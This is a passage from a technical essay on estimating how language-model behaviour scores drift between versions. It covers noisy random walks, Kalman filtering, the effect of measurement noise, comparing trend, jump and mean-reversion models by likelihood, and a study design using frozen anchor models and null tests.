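and so on. Each difference has variance σ² + 2s². Neighboring differences share one error with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −s². If the March test reads too high by chance, the change from February to March looks too large and the change from March to April too small. Adding twice the covariance therefore removes the noise:

σ² = variance + 2 × covariance

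s² = −covariance

In the example, the differences have a variance of 9 + 8 = 17, so an evaluator who ignored noise would report a σ of 4.1 instead of 3. The covariance is −4, and adding twice that to 17 recovers the true drift variance of 9.

For tests Δ months apart, ignoring noise inflates σ² by 2s²/Δ, so the error grows as tests become more frequent. These are the values that the evaluator in the example would get, on average, with the true σ still at 3:

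| Time between tests | Apparent σ, points per root month |
|---|---|
| Three months | 3.4 |
| One month | 4.1 |
| A quarter of a month | 6.4 |
| One day | 15.8 |

*Estimating eddy diffusivities from noisy Lagrangian observations* (2009) derives a bias of the same form in estimates of how quickly eddies scatter particles. Noise has a worse effect on a rate, giving the rate of change between two observations a variance of 2s²/Δ², according to *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025). Two tests a day apart with errors of 2 points would give a monthly rate with a standard deviation of 85 points, even if the model had not changed.

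Vestergaard (2015), in *Optimizing experimental parameters for tracking of diffusing particles*, recommends a covariance-based estimator of this kind for tracking single molecules under a microscope. Such recordings can contain many positions, but the example here has only eight differences. With so few, if the true σ² is 9, its estimate has a standard error of about 11.5 even when μ is known, and is negative roughly one time in five. A variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate only shows that the series is too short to separate drift from noise.

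### How uncertain is σ?

Even perfect tests would leave σ very uncertain. Nine versions give eight differences, and estimating μ uses up one of them, which leaves seven degrees of freedom. Without noise, 7 × (estimated σ²)/σ² follows a chi-square distribution, which lies between 1.69 and 16.01 with 95% probability. If the estimated σ is 3, the interval for the true one runs from

√(7 × 9/16.01) = 2.0 to √(7 × 9/1.69) = 6.1

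Noise widens this further, but by less if s² is known in advance, and null tests can supply it. The table gives the smallest standard error that any unbiased estimate of σ² could have in the example if μ is known. In the last column, the same total number of questions is divided among 33 tests, a quarter of a month apart, so each test is noisier.

| Measurement noise | Nine monthly tests | 33 smaller tests |
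|---|---|---|
| s² unknown | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| s² known | 7.2 | 7.6 |

Vestergaard advises experimenters to record more images even if each is less precise. The table supports that advice only when the noise must also be estimated from the series. Extra tests bring no gain if s² is already known from null tests, and they never help with a snapshot that stays fixed between releases.

An error in s² causes an error in the estimate of σ². If the true s were 3 points and the evaluator assumed 2, the corrected variance would be 9 + 18 − 8 = 19, and σ would appear to be 4.4. Running null tests minutes apart can lead to such an underestimate of s. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) tracked one dated snapshot of GPT-4o on a physics task, averaging ten replies at each time point. A regression showed no trend (p = 0.303), but the scores varied with the day of the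 week and, apparently, the time of day. Two consecutive runs would miss that variation, so it would look like drift in monthly tests run at different hours. Testing at the same hour on the same weekday would remove most of it.

### Uneven dates and known noise

Versions appear at irregular intervals, and some tests have more questions than others. A state-space model handles both. It treats the true score as a hidden state and uses a procedure called the Kalman filter to update an estimate of it after each test. Let m be the current estimate of the score and P the variance of its error. Each test takes three steps:

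1. Predict the score after Δ months, m′ = m + μΔ, and the variance of that prediction, P′ = P + σ²Δ.
2. Compare the prediction with the test. The surprise is v = y − m′, and its expected variance is F = P′ + s².
3. Move the estimate part of the way towards the test. With K = P′/F, the new estimate is m′ + Kv and its variance is (1 − K)P′.

Suppose the first version in the example scores 80%, the next scores 85%, and μ is zero. If the tests are a month apart, K is 13/17 and the new estimate is 83.8%. The estimate is 84.4% if the tests are three months apart and 82.6% if they are one day apart. One day leaves little time for real change, so the filter treats almost half of the rise as noise.

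The filter needs values for μ and σ, which the evaluator finds by trial. For each pair of values, the log-likelihood is

−½ Σ [ln(2πF) + v²/F]

summed over all tests after the first. The best pair gives the highest total. If σ is too small, the surprises are larger than F allows, and if it is too large, the first term becomes a penalty. A 95% interval for σ contains the values whose log-likelihood, with μ chosen afresh for each, is within 1.92 of the maximum. With a short series, this range often reaches zero.

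Software will return an estimate even when the data contain too little information to support it. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated series of 100 observations with known parameters and tried to recover them. In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated states was at least 1.5 times what it would have been with the true parameters. Most of these failures occurred when measurement noise was larger than the real changes. Using series of 500 observations didn't eliminate the problem, and giving the software the true noise level didn't always do so. The main simulations used a model that pulls the state back towards a norm, and a pure random walk caused less trouble. But no provider has released 100 versions of one model, so evaluators should publish the whole interval for σ and not only the best estimate.

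### What the uncertainty does to a forecast

A developer usually wants these estimates in order to say something about the future. If a score follows the random walk and noise is negligible, a forecast h months ahead has variance

σ²h + σ²h²/T

The first part comes from future random change and the second from not knowing μ. They are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the series. In the example, random change causes most of the uncertainty in a forecast for the next month, while not knowing μ causes most of it in a forecast for the next year.

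The probability of crossing a safety limit is harder still to estimate. If μ is known to be zero, the probability that a score falls by a points at some time within h months is

2Φ(−a / (σ√h))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a fall of 10 points within a year, a σ of 3 gives 34%. The two ends of the interval for σ, 2.0 and 6.1, give about 15% and 64%.

Ecologists have argued for decades about whether such forecasts are worth making. As Hakoyama recounts, Fieberg and Ellner concluded in 2000 that extinction forecasts are reliable only over 10% to 20% of the period already observed, which would be about one month for eight months of data. Hakoyama replies that the uncertainty is greatest for intermediate risks, and that a short series can be enough when the true risk is very low or very high. The same applies to language models. If the random walk holds, a fall of 30 points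 within a month is extremely unlikely even with σ at 6.1, so the developer in the example could reasonably rule it out. The developer could say little about the chance of a 10-point fall within a year.

### Pooling traits and model families

An evaluator who can't get more versions can measure more traits on each one. If ten traits had the same σ and changed independently, the estimate would have 70 degrees of freedom instead of seven, and the interval around an estimated σ of 3 would shrink from 2.0–6.1 to 2.6–3.6.

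Neither assumption is safe. One round of training can move several traits together. If the changes in any two traits have a correlation of ρ, the earlier formula for models from the same family also applies to an average μ over K traits. For a common σ², the correlation is squared, so K traits are worth

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ²] independent traits

With a correlation of 0.5 between traits, ten traits provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones for estimating an average μ, and 3.1 for estimating a common σ². Pooling therefore helps less with the drift rate, which is already harder to estimate than the drift variance. Traits that move in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average μ.

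Pooling model families adds the assumption that developers' products drift in similar ways. Fan and colleagues, for example, tested four open-weight lines with two transitions each. If each line has its own μ, the eight changes leave only four degrees of freedom, and the interval around a σ of 3 would be 1.8 to 8.6. Assuming the same μ for all four lines would narrow it to 2.0 to 6.1, the same as for nine versions of one model. In either case, the two changes in each line aren't fully independent, because both include the middle generation's measurement error.

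A compromise is to let families differ but assume that their drift rates come from one distribution, with a standard deviation of τ between families. The best estimate for a family is then its own rate pulled towards the average of all families. Its own rate gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + v)

where v is the squared standard error of that rate. In the nine-version example v is 1.25. If τ were 0.5 points a month, the weight would be one-sixth, so a family that appeared to drift 3 points a month faster than average would get an estimate of only 0.5 points above average. This protects against overreacting to a noisy series. It also hides a family that really is unusual, and four families are far too few to estimate τ.

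Pooling can't remove an error that all the models share, such as the voters' rising standards in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Averaging over more models would only make the wrong rate look more precise. Subtracting the shift in unchanged models tested in the same round helps, but it adds their noise to each score. Four of the 18 models in that study still had a significant trend after the correction.

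### Has anybody fitted this model to language models?

No published study appears to have fitted a noisy random walk to the scores of successive named versions of a language model. The closest is *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a working paper about Zara, a deployed AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the company micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews, in 14 batches, on nine aspects such as latency and conversation structure. The average of the nine scores, in standard deviations, formed a stability index.

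The reviewers changed during the period, so Zhang and Esposito first had to put the reviewers' scores on one scale. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. The index barely moved in the raw scores (0.002 a month) but rose by 0.102 a month after correction.

They then fitted the random walk by maximum likelihood, treating each batch's sampling noise as known and allowing for uneven gaps between batches. They also accounted for errors shared by batches that received the same reviewer correction. The table gives σ per root week, in standard deviations for the index and in percentage points for critical failures, such as badly unsynchronized sound and video.

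| Measure | Changes included | σ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Stability index | All | 0.075 (0.041–0.142) |
| Stability index | Excluding three logged software updates | 0.086 (0.041–0.180) |
| Stability index | Also excluding a rise in late May | 0.000 (0.000–0.151) |
| Critical failures | All | 0.93 (0.26–2.11) |

Excluding the updates the company had logged hardly changed the index's estimated drift variance, so those updates didn't account for most of the movement. An unlogged change, a vendor's update to a model under a fixed name, or a different mix of candidates could have caused it. Excluding the late-May rise as well reduced the estimate to zero, so a few steps produced most of the index's drift variance.

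Zhang and Esposito use σ to calculate how long a test result stays useful. Without new tests or updates, after about five weeks the uncertainty about the index would be as large as the biggest change seen at any update. The interval for this estimate runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance precisely. Using log-odds would have kept their forecast for critical failures from including impossible rates below zero. They worked in percentage points, and after twelve weeks the forecast has a standard deviation of 2.9 points around a rate of about 2.5%.

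Their random walk has no μ, but their results allow a rough estimate. The index rose by 0.53 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07, in the 4.4 months from late March to August 10. That is 0.12 a month. With their σ, the endpoint formula gives this rate a standard error of about 0.07. The agent almost certainly scored better in August than in March, but there is only weak evidence that it had a lasting tendency to improve. The standard error of 0.021 in their separate trend regression is much smaller because the regression doesn't allow for random changes that carry over from one batch to the next.

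A rough σ for chatbots can be calculated from the daily scores in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. If μ is zero, the average squared difference between two scores Δ apart is

σ²Δ + 2s²

so its growth with the gap reveals σ². Physicists have traditionally estimated diffusion from the same kind of slope, according to *Maximum likelihood estimates of diffusion coefficients from single-particle tracking experiments* (2020). Four of the five chatbot configurations gave scores 25 days apart that differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. This was 0.06 to 0.14 points more than for scores one day apart. If the differences are roughly normal, σ is about 0.3 to 0.6 points per root month for a typical question, similar to the noise in a single score. The estimate is crude because the scores are whole numbers and some of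 the growth came from temporary changes in the services. It also describes individual questions, and the average over all 40 could drift much less if their changes partly cancel.

*Drift No More?* (2025) uses a similar equation, in which each value equals the previous value plus a systematic change and a random change. But its steps are turns in a single conversation, so its results can't give a value of σ for changes between versions.

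## Can the data tell a random walk from a trend, a jump or a return to a norm?

Every forecast of a behavior score depends on an assumption about how the score moves. The same series could come from a noisy random walk, a trend, sudden jumps, or a process that keeps returning to a norm. These processes differ greatly in how far a model's refusal rate could be from today's value in three years. Nine or ten scores are rarely enough to tell them apart, and several common measurement errors produce similar patterns.

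### Four candidate processes

In this table, x is the true score, dx is its change over a short time dt, and dW is a random shock with variance dt.

| Process | How the score changes | Variance after time t |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | dx = σdW | σ²t |
| Walk with trend | dx = μdt + σdW | σ²t, around an average that moves by μt |
| Mean reversion | dx = κ(m − x)dt + σdW | Levels off at σ²/2κ |
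| Jumps at updates | x changes by J at each update, with λ updates a month on average | λE[J²]t, if the average jump is zero |

In the mean-reversion equation, m is the norm and κ is the strength of the pull towards it. The expected distance from the norm halves every ln 2/κ units of time. When κ is zero, the equation becomes a random walk. Yu notes in *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter* (2012) that economists have used the same equation for short-term interest rates.

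The next table gives the standard deviation of the score in percentage points, assuming σ is 3 points per root month. The jumps have a standard deviation of 6 points and come once every four months on average, so they have the same variance per month as the random walk.

| Months ahead | Random walk, with or without trend | Mean reversion, half-life 3 months | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
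| 4 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| 36 | 18.0 | 4.4 | 18.0 |

A random walk and mean reversion are almost indistinguishable after one month, but after three years the random walk's spread is four times as large. Tests spaced far apart therefore give the best evidence for or against a norm. *Fluctuating selection* (2010) describes a case in which biologists ruled out a random walk, mainly because it predicted that differences would grow substantially over time.

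Random variation can also hide a real trend. If a score falls by 1 point a month on average and the standard deviation of the monthly changes (σ) is 3, the score will rise in 37% of months and in 12% of years. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), which discusses human evolution, points out that such a series looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. Frequent reversals are therefore weak evidence against a slow decline.

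The choice of process also determines what a drift rate means. In a random walk with a σ of 3, dividing a typical change by the elapsed time gives 3 points a month over one month but only 1 over nine months, even though the process hasn't changed. Traditional measures of evolutionary rates in paleontology also depend strongly on the length of the interval. Hunt (2012), in *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, proposes treating a rate as a parameter of a stated process. For a language model, an evaluator would report σ for a random walk or μ for a trend, and name the process.

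### Why jumps are the natural starting point

A deployed model's weights change only when the provider replaces them, so its behavior should stay constant between updates and jump at each one. The daily record of gpt-3.5-turbo in *ChatLog* fit this pattern, with two jumps in 207 days. Changes to system prompts and reasoning settings usually cause jumps too. A phased rollout is an exception, because the average score changes gradually as the provider moves more customers to the new version.

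Jumps and a random walk can have the same variance but different short-term risks. With the jumps in the table, 78% of months have no update, yet the chance that the score is at least 10 points lower after one month is about 1.3%, compared with 0.04% for the random walk. After many updates, the jumps add up to something close to a random walk, so the distinction matters much less for a forecast three years ahead.

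If the update dates are hidden, the update rate λ and the size of the jumps are hard to separate. One update a month with a standard deviation of 3 points and one every four months with a standard deviation of 6 both give a variance of 9 a month. Counting visible jumps doesn't solve the problem. With an s of 2 points in each test, comparing the tests just before and after each update would detect about 18% of the jumps in the first case and 40% in the second. The evaluator would undercount the updates and overestimate their typical size, because small jumps are hard to distinguish from noise.

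Known release dates allow a direct test of whether behavior wanders continuously during development or changes independently with each release. For example, the intervals between changes to the model behind the name deepseek-chat ranged from 7 to 150 days. If behavior wanders continuously, a change after 150 days should have about 21 times the variance of a change after 7 days. If each release brings an independent change of the same typical size, the interval should make no difference. An evaluator with scores for all the releases could compare these predictions, but nine or ten changes would be enough to settle only a very clear case.

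### Errors that look like a process

Measurement noise can look like mean reversion, because neighboring changes share an error with opposite signs. Their correlation in a noisy random walk is

−s²/(σ² + 2s²)

which is −0.24 for monthly tests with a σ of 3 and an s of 2. Mean reversion without noise gives a correlation of −(1 − φ)/2, where φ = e^(−κ) is the share of a departure from the norm that remains after a month. An evaluator who ignored the noise would therefore estimate φ at 0.53 and report that the model returns halfway to its norm in about a month, even though nothing is pulling it back.

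Comparing scores across longer gaps would eventually expose the mistake. The difference between scores a year apart would have a standard deviation of 10.8 points under the noisy random walk, but 6.0 under the wrongly inferred mean reversion. Null tests are quicker because they measure s directly.

Short series cause a second bias in the same direction, even without noise. The usual way to estimate φ is to regress each score on the one before. Because the evaluator has to estimate the norm from the same scores, and a series always has scores on both sides of its own average, it will seem to return to that average. Kiviet and Phillips (2009), in *Higher-order asymptotic expansions of the least-squares estimation bias*, give the statistician Maurice Kendall's approximation from 1954:

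bias in φ ≈ −(1 + 3φ)/n

where n is the number of transitions. Nine monthly scores give an n of 8. If the true φ is 0.9, the bias is −0.46 and the average estimate is 0.44, which turns a half-life of 6.6 months into one of less than a month. In simulations by Kiviet and Phillips, the bias ranged from about 10% of the true value with 50 observations to 40% or more with 10. The approximation is least reliable near φ = 1, which is the random walk itself, and Kendall said that he doubted it there.

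Testing more often doesn't remove this bias, because it depends on the length of the series in months. Yu derives an approximation for the bias in κ when the norm is already known and tests are very frequent:

(1/T) × [2 − (1 − e^(−2κT))/(κT)]

Over eight months with a true κ of 0.1, the bias is 0.125, so the estimate is more than twice the true value and the half-life appears to be 3.1 months instead of 6.9. The bias is larger when the norm must also be estimated. Zhou and Yu (2010), in *Asymptotic Distributions of the Least Squares Estimator for Diffusion Processes*, report that estimates of a small κ can remain skewed upwards even with 25,000 daily observations, about a century of trading days. A finding from a year of scores that a model "returns to its norm" therefore needs to be compared with simulated random walks with the same dates and noise.

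Switching to a new judge or a new set of prompts looks like a jump in the model's behavior, and a gradual change in human raters' standards looks like a trend. Rescoring stored replies with the new judge would show whether the switch of judge caused the jump.

The version-by-prompt interaction is harder to catch, because it can persist from one version to the next. Suppose a model gradually becomes more willing to help with requests that begin with "Please", and the evaluator's only prompt begins that way. The measured drift then applies only to that wording. If the interaction under each prompt follows its own random walk with variance ω² per month, the average over K prompts has an apparent drift variance of

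σ² + ω²/K

If σ is 3 and ω is 4, the apparent σ is 5.0 with one prompt and 3.1 with 25. Running that one prompt more often or for more years would still give 5.0. Evaluators also can't assume that newer models are less affected, because *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that the models' response biases did not follow the order of release date or scale.

### Comparing the candidates by likelihood

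Paleontologists have spent decades trying to distinguish similar processes with similarly poor data. A fossil series may consist of a dozen layers at uneven intervals, each with a few specimens to estimate the average size of a tooth or shell. *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution* (Hunt, 2006) describes a method for fitting random walks, trends and stasis to such records. In stasis, a trait varies around a fixed level, which corresponds to mean reversion so fast that each sample is independent of the last.

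The method works on the change d between one sample and the next, as Hunt and Carrano (2010) explain in *Supplemental Material for Hunt and Carrano (2010)*:

1. For each process, calculate the expected change M and its variance V. Over an interval t, a random walk has M = 0 and V = σ²t plus the sampling variance of both averages. A trend has M = μt and the same V. Under stasis, M points back to the fixed level and V doesn't grow with t.
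2. Calculate the log-likelihood of the observed change, −½ ln(2πV) − (d − M)²/2V, and add it up over all the changes.
3. Find the parameter values that give the highest total for each process.
4. Subtract a penalty for the number of parameters and compare the results.

Step 2 treats neighboring changes as independent, although they share an error. Hunt and Carrano also describe a version that accounts for the shared errors by fitting all the samples jointly. It is the better choice for language models, because their test noise can be as large as the real changes.

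The penalty is necessary because a process with more parameters can always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself. A common measure for small samples is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = −2 ln L + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

L is the highest likelihood, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of scores. The process with the lowest AICc has the most support. These are the penalties if the noise in each score is already known:

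| Process | Parameters | Penalty with 9 scores | Penalty with 40 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| Walk with trend | 3 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Mean reversion, or one jump between two stable levels | 4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

With nine scores, a trend has to make the data 11 times as probable as a random walk does just to tie with it, and mean reversion has to make them about 400 times as probable. A real decline of 1 point a month over eight months would raise the log-likelihood by only about 0.9 on average, short of the 2.4 a trend needs to tie. The random walk will therefore usually be preferred to a trend of that size in a short series, and this is only weak evidence that there is no trend.

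More data may still leave two statistical models with nearly equal support. *Trait Evolution*, a teaching page from MindTheGap, compares nine models on a series of 21 samples and converts their AICc differences into weights that add up to 1. A random walk followed by stasis gets 0.469, and one sudden jump between two stable levels gets 0.416. The comparison almost completely rules out a plain random walk, a plain trend and uninterrupted stasis, but it doesn't show whether the trait reached its final level through a random walk or a jump. The equivalent question for a chatbot would be whether its behavior changed over several updates or in one.

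Writing the alternatives as equations at least makes the comparison fair. In *Gradual or pulsed evolution* (2008), Hunt did this for several claims about sudden evolution. One concerned a marine microfossil, *Globorotalia*, that other researchers had described as changing gradually between two stable periods. The best-supported model included both stable periods, but the faster evolution between them had no inherent direction. An evaluator could test a claim that a chatbot "shifted right" between two releases in the same way, by comparing a model with a period of directed change to one with a period of greater volatility.

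Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, applied the method to more than 250 fossil sequences and found that a directional trend was the best-supported model in only 5% of them. This suggests that apparent trends may often be something else, but the 5% figure isn't an estimate for language models, whose developers change them on purpose. The figure may also be low because slow trends are hard to detect in short records.

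Measurement noise can make the method estimate a negative step variance. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, simulated series of ten samples from a random walk with a trend. Hunt's original simulations had recovered both parameters well, but Ergon argues that they used unrealistically small measurement errors. With larger errors, similar to those in real fossil data, the estimated step variance was negative in 397 of 1,000 simulations, and in 439 when the samples were also irregular in timing and size. The estimate was also negative for all four real series that Ergon examined.

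The same simulations gave good estimates of the average step, μ, but Ergon had chosen a strong trend. The trait moved by 10 units on average between two samples, with a random part of only about 3. In the language-model example, the trend is 1 point a month and σ is 3, so the random part is larger than the trend. Ergon also shows two series from a single process with a much larger step variance. Both look directional, but one goes up and the other goes down.

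Evaluators can use software written for fossil data. Hunt and Fricks (2024), in *Analyze Paleontological Time-Series*, document a free package that fits all the processes discussed here except repeated random jumps. It instead offers shifts between a few stable levels. The package needs the average, variance, sample size and date of each sample. For a chatbot, the sample size should be the number of independent questions, not the number of replies. The dates matter because samples can be unevenly spaced. In *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* (2024), the time between neighboring fossil samples varied more than a thousandfold, so the analysis had to use continuous-time versions of these processes.

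The software can also fit a norm that follows an outside variable, such as temperature. In Ergon's data, a model of this kind described the size of a small colonial animal better than a straight trend did. For a chatbot, the outside variable would be the developer's published target for the model's behavior. If the target moves and the score follows it, a return to the norm can look like a jump or a trend.

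### Correction and selection by developers

Even the correct choice among the four processes would describe the combined effect of a model and the people who maintain it. Developers test their models and reverse changes they dislike, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Measurements of public releases therefore show drift with these corrections included, but a safety argument often depends on how the model would behave without them.

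Suppose every update adds a random change with a standard deviation of 6 points, and at each release the developer also removes half of the previous departure from its target. The score will look mean-reverting, with a long-run standard deviation of 6.9 points. Without the correction, the standard deviation would reach 20.8 points after twelve updates. An outsider who estimated the reversion rate κ accurately would learn only how strongly the developer reacts. The estimate would stop applying if the developer cut its testing or stopped caring about the trait, and it wouldn't apply at all to traits that nobody checked.

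Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers may optimize for a fixed set of reference tests while their models drift outside it. A stable score on well-known prompts would then be poor evidence that a model is stable on other prompts. Comparing its scores over time on well-known prompts and on private prompts about the same subject could reveal this hidden drift.

Developers also choose which candidates to release, and this choice alone can create a trend. If candidates differ from the current version by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the developer rejects any that score more than 5 points lower, about one candidate in five fails. The released versions then improve by 2.1 points on average, and their changes have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. An outsider would see an upward trend and a moderate drift variance, and would never see a fall of more than 5 points.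 The trend comes entirely from the developer's test, because training has no tendency to improve the trait. A trait that the developer didn't test would show no such trend.

A change of training method also limits extrapolation, because the drift variance estimated from a year of small fine-tuning updates doesn't apply to a new base model or a new kind of reinforcement learning. Hunt's 2006 method includes a check on whether several sequences share the same parameters. An evaluator could use it to compare the updates before and after a known change of training method, but with four or five updates on each side, it would detect only a very large difference. It is safer to treat a new training method as the start of a new series and widen the forecast.

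### A design that could separate the candidates

Most of these confusions are easier to prevent when collecting data than to remove afterwards.

| Part of the design | What it separates |
|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight models, tested in every round as anchors | Changes in the tested model from changes in the judge or procedure |
| Many wordings of each question, some of them private | General drift from drift under one wording, and from training towards the test |
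| Stored replies, prompts and settings | Real jumps from changes of judge |
| Logged update dates, with tests just before and after | Frequent small jumps from rare large ones |
| Null tests on different days | Mean reversion from measurement noise |
| Several training runs with different seeds | Drift of the training method from accidents of one run |

The anchors should run on the evaluator's own machines and should include models that score in the middle of the scale. If the tested model and the anchors all rise by 5 points in one round, the procedure has probably changed. If s is 2 points and there are four anchors, subtracting the anchors' average change raises the standard error of a change from 2.8 to 3.2 points. This small increase is worth accepting because the subtraction removes an error that more testing would not reduce.

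Anchors can't reveal an interaction between the new version and the prompts, so the evaluator has to keep the results for each wording separate. Occasional new prompts guard against training towards the old ones, and Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating test sets for this reason. The evaluator should run the old and new sets on the same version at least once, or the change of prompts will look like a jump in behavior.

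The spacing of the tests matters more than their number. Testing before and after each update measures the jumps, and comparing results over a year or more shows whether the spread keeps growing. Before starting, the evaluator can simulate each of the four processes with the planned test dates and expected noise, then count how often the analysis identifies the right one. If it does little better than guessing, the evaluator should plan a longer series or make a weaker claim.

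An outside evaluator can do all of this except rerun the training and see the rejected candidates. A developer can keep every candidate's scores, including rejected ones, and record the date and reason for each correction. It can then use the changes before correction to estimate the drift that testing normally hides.

A developer could also continue training from one model in several parallel runs, with different seeds and no corrections, without releasing the resulting models. The spread between runs at each point estimates the variance directly, which avoids a long wait for data. If the score follows a random walk, the variance between runs after twelve months' worth of updates should be 4 times the variance after three. Under mean reversion with a half-life of three months, it should be only 1.3 times as large. Twenty runs would distinguish the two about nine times in ten if the noise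 were negligible. With four runs, the 95% interval for even the standard deviation at a single point would extend from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Twenty runs are affordable for a small open model but probably not for a frontier one, so the first good evidence on which process applies is likely to come from models much smaller than the ones people use.
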